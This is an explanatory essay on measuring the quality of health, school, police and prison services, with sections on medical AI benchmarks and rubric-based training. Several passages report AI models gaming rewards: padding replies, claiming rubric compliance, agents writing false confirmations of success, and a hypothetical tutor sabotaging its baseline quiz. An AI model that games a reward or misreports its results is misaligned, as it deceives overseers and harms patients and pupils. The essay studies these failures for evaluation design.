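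Defenders correctly reply that the score describes a state of health, not the worth of a person, and that a QALY counts the same whoever receives it, but she still comes second. A better response is to count every added year of life as a full year and use health scores only for treatments that make life better rather than longer. However, a drug that adds ten years of constant nausea would then score as high as one that adds ten good years.

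Older patients face a similar disadvantage because they have fewer years to gain. Some people find this unjust, while others think it fair to give someone who has lived 80 years lower priority than someone who has lived 30. Critics also object to adding up QALYs across people, because a benefit of 0.01 QALYs to each of 1,000 people then counts the same as ten healthy years for one dying person. Defenders usually reply that anyone with a fixed budget has to make such comparisons, and that a health service can give extra weight to severe illness if it thinks the plain sum is wrong.

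People also disagree about who should set the scores. Many countries survey the general public, who tend to rate a disability as worse than the people living with it do. Asking patients instead sounds more respectful, but if they rate their lives highly, the measured benefit of curing them shrinks. It is hard to see how to avoid both problems.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to York's index, because it compares similar patients in successive years and never ranks one patient against another. The criticism would apply in full to a scheme that paid hospitals or rewarded an AI triage system per QALY. The hospital or AI system would then gain more from a 30-year-old patient than from an 80-year-old with the same illness.

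### How HealthBench scores an answer

Developers of medical AI mostly grade text. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each of 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, typically about 11 per conversation. The model under test writes the next reply, and another model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, as the news site TechRound reported, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. The score is the total points earned divided by the maximum possible.

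This example uses an invented rubric to show how that could work when a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, which calls for urgent medical attention.

| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to hospital now | 10 | yes | no |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 5 | no | yes |
| Lists warning signs | 5 | no | yes |
| Gives advice on feeding | 5 | no | yes |
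| Suggests what to tell the doctor | 5 | no | yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −10 | no | no |
| **Score** | | 10/30 = 0.33 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

The long reply scores higher, although it leaves out the only thing that matters. The score is built like a cost-weighted activity index, with criteria in place of operations and points in place of unit costs. In both, many low-weight items can make up for a missing high-weight one.

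*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a score of 0.709 for agreement between GPT-4.1, the grader, and physicians, where 1 would be perfect, and notes that physicians agree with each other about as well. That is a sensible standard but not a high one, because doctors often disagree. The average score also hides poor performance in the worst cases. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average on HealthBench within a year, while worst-case performance remained about a third lower, with emergencies among the weak areas.

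In April 2026 OpenAI followed with HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and a score that takes reply length into account. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the first results. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

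OpenAI built the test, ran its own models on it, and deliberately included many hard cases. Even so, 43.7 is an odd score for doctors who could look anything up. Perhaps they answer such questions worse than the models do, or the rubrics give points for material that a doctor would leave out when writing to a colleague, or perhaps both. Before the launch, doctors also tried the product in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. Doctors can evidently find a product almost always acceptable even when it misses two-fifths of the available points, so the rubric measures something other than whether a reply is good enough to use.

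### When the rubric becomes the reward

The same kind of checklist can supply the reward signal in training, with a grader scoring each reply against it. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that Gunjal and colleagues achieved substantially higher HealthBench scores this way than by training on a single overall rating, but what else changes when the score goes up remains an open question.

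Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on about 12,500 medical questions. A weak grader awarded the points in one run, and a much better one did in another. Three leading models from different companies then scored the same replies against the same rubrics, but their scores did not affect the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria on which the model had newly begun to earn points and counted how many of those points all three outside models would not have awarded.

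With the weaker grader, the share of new points that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the better grader, the undeserved share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They read claims into a reply that it did not make, accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the right statement, or gave full marks when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion.

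*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder trick. During training, a model's replies increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the question asked for.

Outside medicine, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents, whose results can be confirmed in a database. An agent may write a polished confirmation of a booking that never went through. A grader with general instructions passed 17.3% of the failed runs. A grader whose rubric came from runs with known results passed 11.5%, but the difference was only three runs, so it is weak evidence that such rubrics help. The more useful finding is that graders fairly often accept a fluent but false report of success, which matters for any medical agent meant to book a scan or send a referral.

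A better grader does not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare a model's replies from before and after it was trained with the better grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost almost three for conciseness, about one for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

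The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something and under 9% to being correct or leaving something out. A physician can list the facts that a good answer contains, but not every way an answer might mislead. HealthBench is better balanced, with 22.5% of its weight on correctness and things to avoid.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to summing rubric points. It uses two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the ordinary score on each conversation's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on a small set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that the training never used, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. Training on summed points raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model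 wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call an ambulance.

In one of the paper's checks, which requires no training, the researchers edited an untrained model's replies to 300 clinical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a risky and needless test did not lower it. Anyone who plans to reward an AI system could run the same check to expose a bad reward before a model learns to exploit it.

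They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only the arithmetic, so that a group of criteria earned points only if the reply met all of them. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Forcing the model to write much shorter replies recovered almost nothing, so length was more a symptom than the cause. The full version of the new method also cancels a group's points if the reply does something disqualifying, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues prefer could still account for much of the loss.

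These experiments used small models, and language models did all the judging. Small models may game a rubric more crudely than large ones, though Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in undeserved points at more than four times the size. The AI judges are a bigger worry because they may share blind spots. But shared blind spots would be more likely to hide a real failure than to produce a false one, and the judges that worked without a rubric also found the decline.

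### Do better-graded decisions make patients healthier?

York's quality factor and a medical rubric measure different stages of care. York's factor is based on outcomes, chiefly survival, and includes almost no information about what the doctor did. A rubric grades the advice in detail, but advice is at best an output, and the patient may be fictional. Neither measures whether care that experts grade more highly leaves people in better health, but two studies in Kenya did.

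Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a tool called AI Consult at these clinics. While the clinician fills in the patient's record, a language model (GPT-4o) reads it and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision.

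Within each of 15 clinics, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Over 11 weeks in early 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool saw 20,589 patients and 49 without it saw 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March, they found fewer errors of every kind among clinicians with the tool:

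| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, rated by physicians | The same, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% |

The clinics also telephoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those treated with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

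The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, while only about 4% of patients were still unwell a week later. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough recover regardless of the treatment the clinician records. Some of the errors may have done harm later or to someone else, as an unnecessary antibiotic can. But many probably had no effect on the patient's health, so preventing them could not change what patients reported by telephone.

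By the usual test, GPT-4.1 was a good grader. It agreed with physicians on whether a record contained a history-taking error slightly more than they agreed with each other. Yet its column shows a much larger benefit for history-taking and treatment than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, because a language model had already checked these records while clinicians were writing them, and the notes may have shifted toward what language models rate highly. The notes were also longer, at about 600 characters compared with 490 without the tool. A model that agrees closely with physicians on single cases is therefore not guaranteed to estimate correctly how much a tool helps if it replaces them as grader.

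Patients' reactions were also an unreliable guide. Patients whose treatment included inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because many had come for an antibiotic and got it. A reward for keeping patients from going elsewhere would therefore have favoured inappropriate prescriptions. The clinicians' feedback had the same problem that ruled out the Friends and Family Test. They rated one in eight of the tool's messages, and 94.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up.

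OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians. The follow-up trial had different funders (the Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*), although some of its researchers work for Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main test, chosen in advance, was a health outcome: treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

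Experts again rated care higher with the tool. In 2,000 records, the odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. The clinics had unequal numbers of patients in the two groups, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed no clear effect. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Agweyu and colleagues also found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, though some of those groups were small.

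The trial makes a large health benefit from the tool unlikely, but a small one would have been very hard to detect. If the tool cut treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial with the usual statistical settings would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group to detect the difference, and more after accounting for similarities among patients of the same clinician. This trial had fewer than 4,700 in each group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take over 100,000 patients.

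The same arithmetic explains why developers train models on rubrics. A grader can score a reply in seconds, whereas a patient's recovery takes two weeks to observe and is almost no evidence of the quality of any single reply. The Kenyan studies tested the assumption behind such training, that patients who receive higher-rated care are healthier. In primary care, that link was too weak to detect among almost 10,000 patients. The studies did not test a model trained on a medical rubric, because Penda's tool ran on a general model with written instructions.

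## How much of a pupil's progress is the school's doing?

The second Kenyan trial could compare patients whose clinicians had the AI tool with patients whose clinicians did not. Statisticians who measure schools have no such comparison, because nearly every child goes to school. Atkinson's principle B still requires attribution, which means deciding how much of a change in outcome the service caused. For schools, the outcome is usually an exam result.

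In England the main results are grades in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. A pupil's grades depend on her teachers, but also on her family, her ability and perhaps a private tutor. The UK Statistics Authority cites evidence that education services account for only about 30% of attainment. Yet the ONS's quality adjustment treats a 1% improvement in its basket of school measures as 1% more output. As with York's untreated patients, this barely distorts measured growth as long as families and abilities hardly change from year to year. But the adjustment goes wrong if, for instance, more parents start paying for tutors.

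Pupils' later earnings would not isolate the school's contribution either. Employers may pay well-qualified people more for what they learned, or because the qualification reveals an ability they already had, which economists call signalling. The UK Statistics Authority notes that the signalling part cannot be credited to government spending, and that private tuition makes the rest harder to attribute.

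### The value-added model

A value-added model estimates a teacher's or school's effect from pupils' results, given their earlier results. *Assessing the Rothstein Falsification Test* gives a simple version:

*A*ᵢ,ᵍ = *α* + *λA*ᵢ,ᵍ₋₁ + Σ *β*ₜ*τ*ₜᵢᵍ + *e*ᵢᵍ

Here *A*ᵢ,ᵍ is the score of pupil *i* in grade *g*, and *A*ᵢ,ᵍ₋₁ is the same pupil's score a year earlier. *λ* is the share of the earlier score that carries over. *τ* is 1 if teacher *t* taught the pupil and 0 if not, and *β*ₜ is that teacher's effect. *α* is a constant, and *e* is everything else.

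Suppose that pupils with an average teacher score 20 marks plus 0.7 times last year's mark (all figures invented).

| Teacher | Last year's marks | Predicted marks | Actual marks | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Ahmed | 40, 50, 60 | 48, 55, 62 | 52, 58, 67 | +4 |
| Mr Brown | 70, 80, 90 | 69, 76, 83 | 68, 77, 80 | −1 |

Mr Brown's class averages 75 marks and Ms Ahmed's 59, but her pupils scored above their predicted marks and his scored below. Three pupils are far too few to judge by, so researchers combine several years of classes and pull estimates based on little data towards the average.

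More data removes only some of the errors. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, splits a teacher's average difference into four parts:

average difference = *μ* + *b* + *v* + *e*

The first, *μ*, is the teacher's real effect. Both *b* and *v* come from advantages her pupils have that the model leaves out, but *b* is the same every year and *v* varies. The last, *e*, is noise, such as a dog barking outside on the day of the test. Over many years *v* and *e* average out, but *b* does not. If Ms Ahmed always gets children whose parents pay for tutors, and the tutors add 3 marks, the model will keep estimating her effect at 4 marks when it is really 1.

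### Can next year's teacher change last year's marks?

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what her pupils learned in fourth grade. The economist Rothstein used this fact to test value-added models. He found that pupils' gains in fourth grade differed strongly depending on which fifth-grade classroom they later joined, as if future teachers had caused past progress. The more likely explanation is that schools sort pupils. Parents ask for a particular teacher, or a head teacher gives the restless children to someone who copes well with them, and the teacher's score then rises or falls because of the pupils she was given.

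*Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) showed that the test performs poorly in small samples, and that no version of it works well if the equation misdescribes how pupils learn. The test also does not measure how large the bias is.

The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff used New York City's records of staff changes to estimate the size of the bias. If a fourth-grade teacher with high value added leaves a school, the next fourth grade there should score lower, by the amount her value added predicts. About 96% of the predicted change appeared, as the three economists recall in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017), their reply to Rothstein's article of the same name.

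Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got almost the same result. He then looked at the same pupils' marks from the year before they had these teachers. A change of staff should not affect those earlier marks, but they moved by about 14% of the predicted change, which suggests that better teachers tended to arrive along with better-prepared pupils. His preferred estimate is that about 85% of a predicted change is real.

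Chetty and colleagues replied that the earlier marks are a bad check, because researchers calculate value added from past marks in the same schools, so a lucky year can raise both the earlier marks and the value added. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the suspicious association in New York fell from 0.171 to 0.052, too small to distinguish from zero. Rothstein answered this well by finding a similar association when he replaced the earlier marks with predictions from family background, which don't use test scores. Chetty and colleagues found no such pattern in New York, and pointed out that allowing for it in North Carolina lowers the estimate only from 93.3% to 89.8%.

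By the end the two sides were arguing over whether 86% or 96% of the measured differences between teachers are real. This hardly matters for predicting the average benefit of a policy, but it can matter a lot for judging one teacher, because a model can be right on average and wrong about the same people every year. Rothstein estimates that bias would misclassify around 25% of teachers even in a best case, and Chetty and colleagues concede that their method does not measure errors of this kind. Chetty was also an expert witness in a California lawsuit over teachers' job protection, in which Rothstein testified for the defence.

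Researchers also disagree about how much teachers affect pupils' later lives. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. They estimated that a teacher one standard deviation better than average (roughly, better than 84% of teachers) raised her pupils' earnings at 28 by 1.3%, and that replacing a teacher from the bottom 5% with an average one would be worth about $250,000 in lifetime income per classroom. Rothstein, whose data ended with high school, found that long-run effects shrank by 33% to 80% once he allowed for differences between pupils. In the staff-change analysis, he could no longer distinguish them from zero, but his sample was too small to rule out large effects. Value added based on tests does seem to contain real information about teaching, but its connection to pupils'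 later lives is much less certain.

### Teachers' effects on behaviour

A teacher may also affect things that tests don't measure. Jackson (2019), in *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, used data on about 574,000 ninth-grade pupils in North Carolina. He combined absences, suspensions, course grades and promotion to the next grade into an index of behaviour, and estimated each teacher's value added separately for test scores and for the index.

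| Teacher better than 85% of others at improving | Rise in pupils' chance of finishing high school on time |
|---|---|
| Test scores | 0.12 percentage points |
| Behaviour | 1.46 percentage points |

Skill at improving behaviour and skill at raising test scores overlap less than one might expect. Among the third of teachers who improved behaviour most, only 58% were above average at raising test scores.

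Part of the gap in the table probably comes from how Jackson built the index. It includes course grades, and a pupil has to pass courses to graduate, so the index is more closely tied to graduation than a test score is. Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact*, left course grades out and still found a difference. They linked the state's school records to its arrest records. Teachers who were one standard deviation better at improving behaviour lowered their pupils' later contact with the criminal justice system by 2% to 4%. Teachers who were better at raising test scores had no detectable effect on arrests, although they sent more pupils to college. Even so, all the researchers' measures together, which covered test scores, behaviour and study habits, explained no more than 4% of the differences in teachers' effects on arrests.

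Records of behaviour are also easier to fake than test scores, since a teacher can improve them by reporting less misconduct or giving higher grades. Jackson suggests judging a teacher by how her pupils behave the following year, when she no longer keeps their records. Rose and colleagues did this with suspensions and absences.

### How Progress 8 ranks schools

England has applied a simple value-added model to whole schools. Progress 8, which the government introduced in 2016 as its headline measure of secondary schools, compares a pupil's GCSE results across eight subjects with the national average for pupils who had the same test results at 11. A school's score is the average difference, in grades per subject. *A review and evaluation of secondary school accountability in England* (Prior, Jerrim and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the 2018/19 table for Bristol, where St Bede's Catholic College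 had much better exam results than Bristol Metropolitan Academy but a lower Progress 8 score. The academy's pupils were half a grade per subject ahead of similar pupils elsewhere, while those at St Bede's were 0.17 of a grade ahead, which is statistically indistinguishable from average.

The government deliberately left family background out of the calculation. When Prior and colleagues added pupils' age, gender, ethnicity, language, special needs, poverty and neighbourhood, 681 of about 3,000 schools moved by 500 places or more in a national table, and 128 of them moved by more than 1,000. These schools moved this far even though the two versions of the score have a correlation of 0.89, which would reassure most people checking one measure against another.

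It is unclear whether the adjusted or the unadjusted score is fairer. If poor children progress more slowly because of their circumstances at home, the unadjusted score marks down the schools that teach them. If they progress more slowly because schools in poor areas have worse teaching, the adjustment hides the difference the score should reveal. The government objected to the adjustment because schools might set lower targets for poor children. Exam data cannot show which explanation is right, because poverty and poor teaching would affect the results in the same way.

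Prior and colleagues also found that differences between schools account for only 12% of the variation in pupils' progress. If every below-average school rose to the average, the typical pupil would gain one grade in two of the eight subjects.

Progress 8 assigns credit crudely when pupils move. If a pupil changes school for the final year, all her progress counts towards the new school's score, including four years of progress made elsewhere, and none counts towards the old school's. Schools therefore have a reason to shed pupils who are falling behind. The measure also needs a baseline, and the pupils who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 had none because the government cancelled the tests for 11-year-olds in 2020 and 2021.

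### One exam result, twelve years of school

The ONS had to divide credit between years. GCSE results in 2018 reflect teaching since those pupils started school in 2006, and it would be odd to count all of an improvement as output of 2018. The ONS therefore uses a cohort-split model, which spreads each cohort's result over its earlier years in school. The UK Statistics Authority has changed the weights for secondary schools:

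| School year | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reception to Year 5 (six years) | 2% each | none |
| Year 6 | 3% | none |
| Year 7 | 5% | 20% |
| Year 8 | 10% | 20% |
| Year 9 | 15% | 20% |
| Year 10 | 25% | 20% |
| Year 11 | 30% | 20% |

Primary schools were left out because the ONS already adjusts their output using primary results, so the old weights counted those years twice. The Authority chose equal weights for the rest because it had no good evidence for any other weighting.

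The model worked acceptably until the pandemic. Suppose the pandemic cut the attainment of pupils who finished Year 11 in 2021 by 10%. These pupils had finished Year 9 in the summer of 2019, before the pandemic began. The old weights would still assign 45% of the loss to Year 9 and earlier, so the statistics would wrongly show that the disruption in 2020 had made teaching worse in 2018. The new weights on their own would increase the error, because they put 60% on Years 7 to 9.

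The Authority's solution was to stop the model from attributing pandemic losses to earlier years. For cohorts in school during the pandemic, the ONS sets the contribution of each year before 2020–21 at the average for the same year group over the previous five years, and assigns the remainder to the later years. If a normal cohort scores 100, each of its five years contributes 20. If the 2021 cohort scores 90, Years 7 to 10 keep their 20 points each and Year 11 gets 10. Applied literally, this attributes the whole shortfall to the final year, including any learning lost when schools first closed in March 2020, but that is a smaller error than attributing part of it to teaching in 2017.

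The ONS had first tried estimates of "learning loss", the number of months by which pupils had fallen behind. But it had already reduced its measure of the quantity of education to allow for missed lessons, so it risked counting the same damage twice, as both fewer lessons and worse ones.

### Credit assignment in reinforcement learning

AI developers call this difficulty credit assignment. An AI tutor may send 40 messages before a pupil takes a quiz, and the reward comes only with the result. The training algorithm has to divide the credit among the messages. The simplest algorithms give all 40 equal credit, like the ONS's new weights. Others discount, giving less credit to messages further from the quiz, like the old weights. Many also subtract a baseline, the result expected at that point in the session, and reinforce only the difference. This is much like value added.

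Assigning credit crudely does less harm in AI training than in national accounts because training involves more repetition. A misleading explanation earns credit whenever the pupil happens to pass anyway, but over thousands of sessions it is followed by failure more often than a good explanation is, so its average credit falls. The ONS sees each cohort go through school only once, so it cannot observe how the same pupils would have done with a different teacher.

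Collecting more sessions does not reveal why scores rose if something outside the agent changed at the same time as the agent's behaviour. If the tutor starts giving longer explanations in the same month that the school switches to an easier quiz, every session will seem to show that longer explanations raise scores, and more sessions will only make that wrong conclusion seem more certain. The developer needs sessions from the same month with the old style of explanation, which is the kind of comparison the ONS lacked.

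### When grades rise, have pupils learned more?

All these methods assume that a grade means the same thing from year to year. The quality adjustment added 25% to measured education output between 1997 and 2019, about 1% a year, and that figure depends on this assumption.

Grades can rise because pupils know more or because examiners give the same work a higher grade, which is called grade inflation. The UK Statistics Authority explains that policy on grade inflation changed. The share of pupils with top grades grew from 1997 to 2010. The Education Act 2011 then gave Ofqual, England's exams regulator, the job of keeping standards comparable, and from 2012 the share grew much more slowly. As a result, the published statistics showed school productivity growing faster under Labour governments than under the Conservative-led ones that followed. The Authority calls this reading an unhelpful simplification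 but left the question to academic researchers.

Strict grading alone does not solve the problem. If a regulator gave top grades to a fixed share of pupils every year, grades could never rise, and the quality adjustment would be zero however much pupils learned, which is also the fault of the inputs-equal-outputs convention. Ofqual takes an approach between fixed quotas and lenient grading, which can produce growth without learning. It lets grades rise when it has evidence that attainment has risen, so it needs a source of evidence other than grades.

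### The National Reference Test

That source is the National Reference Test, which a sample of Year 11 pupils in England has taken every year since 2017, a few months before their GCSEs. *National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) describes how it works. Each pupil spends an hour on one of eight booklets in either English or maths. Some questions recur from year to year, so statisticians can put all the pupils since 2017 on one scale. They matched the 2017 results to that year's GCSE grades, and now estimate what share of pupils would reach the same standard. The test does not count towards pupils' grades, and no school gains by coaching for it.

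GCSE grades run from 1 to 9, with 9 the highest. These are some of the estimates, each with a margin of error between 1.2 and 1.8 points:

| Year | Maths, grade 7 or above | English, grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.9% | 69.9% |
| 2019 | 22.6% | 66.0% |
| 2020 | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| 2023 | 20.0% | 66.1% |
| 2024 | 22.3% | 65.1% |
| 2025 | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| 2026 | 23.9% | 66.1% |

Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) records that in August 2026 the regulator told exam boards to set lower grade boundaries in maths for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have, because the test showed a real improvement. Ofqual made no change in English, where it saw no clear and sustained decline. The difference is hard to understand, because English has been at least three points below its 2017 level in each of the last five years, while maths was back at its 2017 level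 as recently as 2023. Ofqual is not simply eager to raise grades, since it declined to do so in maths in 2019, 2024 and 2025. But a regulator that acted on improvements more readily than on declines would slowly inflate grades, even if the test were accurate.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Results tend to be poor in the first year of a new exam and then improve as teachers get used to it, and 2017 was the first year of the current GCSEs. Maths is up by 4 points since 2017 but by only 1.3 since 2019.

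Nobody has a reason to cheat on a test with no stakes, but pupils also have little reason to try. Pupils in 2026 reported trying less hard than those in 2017, and participation has fallen from 88% to just over 80%. Ofqual's modelling suggests that lower motivation explains part of the decline in English but none of the rise in maths. The test samples about 20 pupils per school in each subject, which is enough for a national estimate but too few to rank schools.

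The test covers two subjects in one country. The ONS has used it to fill gaps in the data left by the pandemic for the rest of the UK and for primary schools, although its own analysis found that the test did not follow the trends in primary results. The UK Statistics Authority saw no other option. The test also doesn't show how much of a pupil's progress is due to the school, since a pupil with a private tutor does better on it too.

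### Baselines and grades for an AI tutor

A developer might want to reward a school's AI tutor for pupils' progress, measured as the difference between their scores on quizzes at the start and end of term. If the tutor runs the first quiz, it can raise its reward by explaining the questions badly, and training may well teach it to do so. It is safer to compare the final score with one predicted from tests the school held before the tutor arrived, using a formula the developer fixes in advance. The calculation also has to include pupils who give up on the tutor, because otherwise the tutor could raise its reward by driving away weak pupils.

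Such a baseline doesn't solve Ms Ahmed's problem. A firm that sells its tutor mainly to schools with ambitious parents will see high value added whatever the tutor does. Researchers who study teachers can seldom assign pupils at random, so they rely on staff changes and statistical controls. A developer can often give the tutor to a random half of the classes. The difference in results between the two halves at the end of the year then estimates the tutor's own contribution, without any need to model parents' influence.

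The end-of-year marks also have to come from someone else. When teachers assessed their own pupils in place of exams during the pandemic, the ONS decided it could not use the grades. A tutor that marks its own pupils' work is in the same position as those teachers, and so is a firm that writes the final test or sets the pass mark. An outside examiner could test a sample of pupils, as the National Reference Test does. The examiner's test would have to remain a held-out measure, meaning that it plays no part in training, pay or ranking. The National Reference Test can reuse its questions because no school gains from knowing them, but a tutor rewarded on the same questions every year could learn to teach little else.

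## Who decides how much each aim counts?

Even if a head teacher knew exactly how much an AI tutor had raised her pupils' marks, she would still have to decide how much marks count compared with confidence or attendance. Police forces have more aims to weigh. According to the UK Statistics Authority, they prevent and solve crime, control crowds, look for missing people, attend road accidents and fight terrorism. If a force solves 5% more burglaries but finds 5% fewer missing people, whether its output has risen or fallen depends on how much each counts.

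The problem can arise even within health care, as with the choice in the European accounting rules between one more year in good health and two in bad health. A calculation in QALYs settles the choice only after someone has given bad health a score, so the disagreement becomes one about what the score should be. If a year in bad health scores 0.4, two of them are worth 0.8 QALYs, less than the single good year, but if it scores 0.6, they are worth 1.2, which is more.

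For the police, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) takes the main weights from the forces' own budgets. The ONS says its current methods directly measure about 52% of police output by counting criminal investigations, missing-person cases and serious road collisions. A survey of police time identified 36 kinds of public safety and welfare work, but only two had good enough data to count. For everything else, including crime prevention, the ONS still sets output equal to inputs.

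Weighting police activities by their budgets assumes that police chiefs already have their priorities right. If chiefs move money from missing people to burglary, later weights move the same way, so the statistic can't show that the shift was a mistake.

### Five sources of weights

The UK Statistics Authority wanted weights that reflect society's preferences as objectively as possible, and its 2025 review considered five sources for them. One was the wellbeing year (WELLBY), which is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year.

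| Source | What it assumes | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | What people pay shows how much they value something | People with little money, and services that nobody sells |
| Time use | An hour is worth the same whatever people do with it | People who can't choose how to spend their time, and benefits that take no time, such as not being burgled |
| Votes or surveys | People know what they want and report it honestly | Children, most convicted prisoners, and anyone who doesn't vote or reply |
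| Laws and regulations | Elected representatives choose as citizens would | People without a vote, and aims that nobody wrote down |
| Wellbeing years | A point of life satisfaction means the same for everyone | Small children, people too ill to answer, and benefits that people don't notice |

These sources can give very different weights. Most people spend no time with the police in a normal year, so weights based on citizens' time would count policing for almost nothing. Prices would give more weight to whatever rich people want, because they can pay more for it. Wellbeing years avoid that problem, since a point counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one. But people who have got used to bad conditions may report being fairly satisfied.

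The ONS already uses several kinds of weight. In adult social care, it measures how well services meet people's needs in eight areas, including food, safety and dignity. It takes the weights for these areas from a survey of people who receive care in the community. These people know more about care than the general public does, but someone with advanced dementia is unlikely to have taken part.

According to the UK Statistics Authority, the ONS judges the severity of bullying in schools by comparing the life satisfaction of pupils who report it with that of pupils who don't. It also adjusts for the gap in results between disadvantaged primary pupils and their classmates. The weight on that gap is the share of primary school funding the government sets aside for disadvantaged pupils, so narrowing the gap counts for less if ministers cut that share.

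Denmark uses expert judgment, which is not among the five sources. According to *Public sector productivity measurement issues trends challenges and outlook*, its statisticians use experts' weights to adjust for quality in the care of a limited set of illnesses.

### From the inspection regime to the prison index

For prisons, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives safety 37.5% of the quality adjustment, escapes 33.3% and reoffending 29.2%. The UK Statistics Authority says the ONS based these weights on how much each topic counted in the inspection regime. The ONS treated that regime as the best available approximation of society's preferences because ministers, who come from the politicians voters elect, set it out in Parliament. In its own article, the ONS instead attributes the weights to the prison performance statistics for 2014–15. On either account, the link between votes and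 the weights is remote, and it is doubtful that any voter considered the 37.5% figure.

The inspection regime's aims included decency as well as safety. But the safety measure counts only assaults, self-harm and deaths, so keeping prisoners in filthy cells doesn't directly lower a prison's measured quality.

The safety measure also has its own weights. The Office for National Statistics compares deaths with serious assaults using the cost to society of workplace injuries. A serious assault counts the same as an injury that keeps an employee off work for at least seven days, and a suicide or homicide counts the same as a fatal accident at work. This is practical, but it assumes that the relative harm of injuries at work is a good guide to the relative harm of violence in prison.

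The percentages also mean little without the scale of each measure. The ONS first considered measuring quality by the inverse of the escape rate. Suppose a prison system holds 80,000 people and escapes fall from two to one. The inverse doubles, and with a weight of a third this raises the prison service's overall measured quality by 33%. The ONS therefore chose to measure how far escapes are below an old target of 0.05% of prisoners, which here is 40 escapes. That distance grows from 38 to 39, or 2.6%, and with the same weight overall quality rises by about 0.9%.

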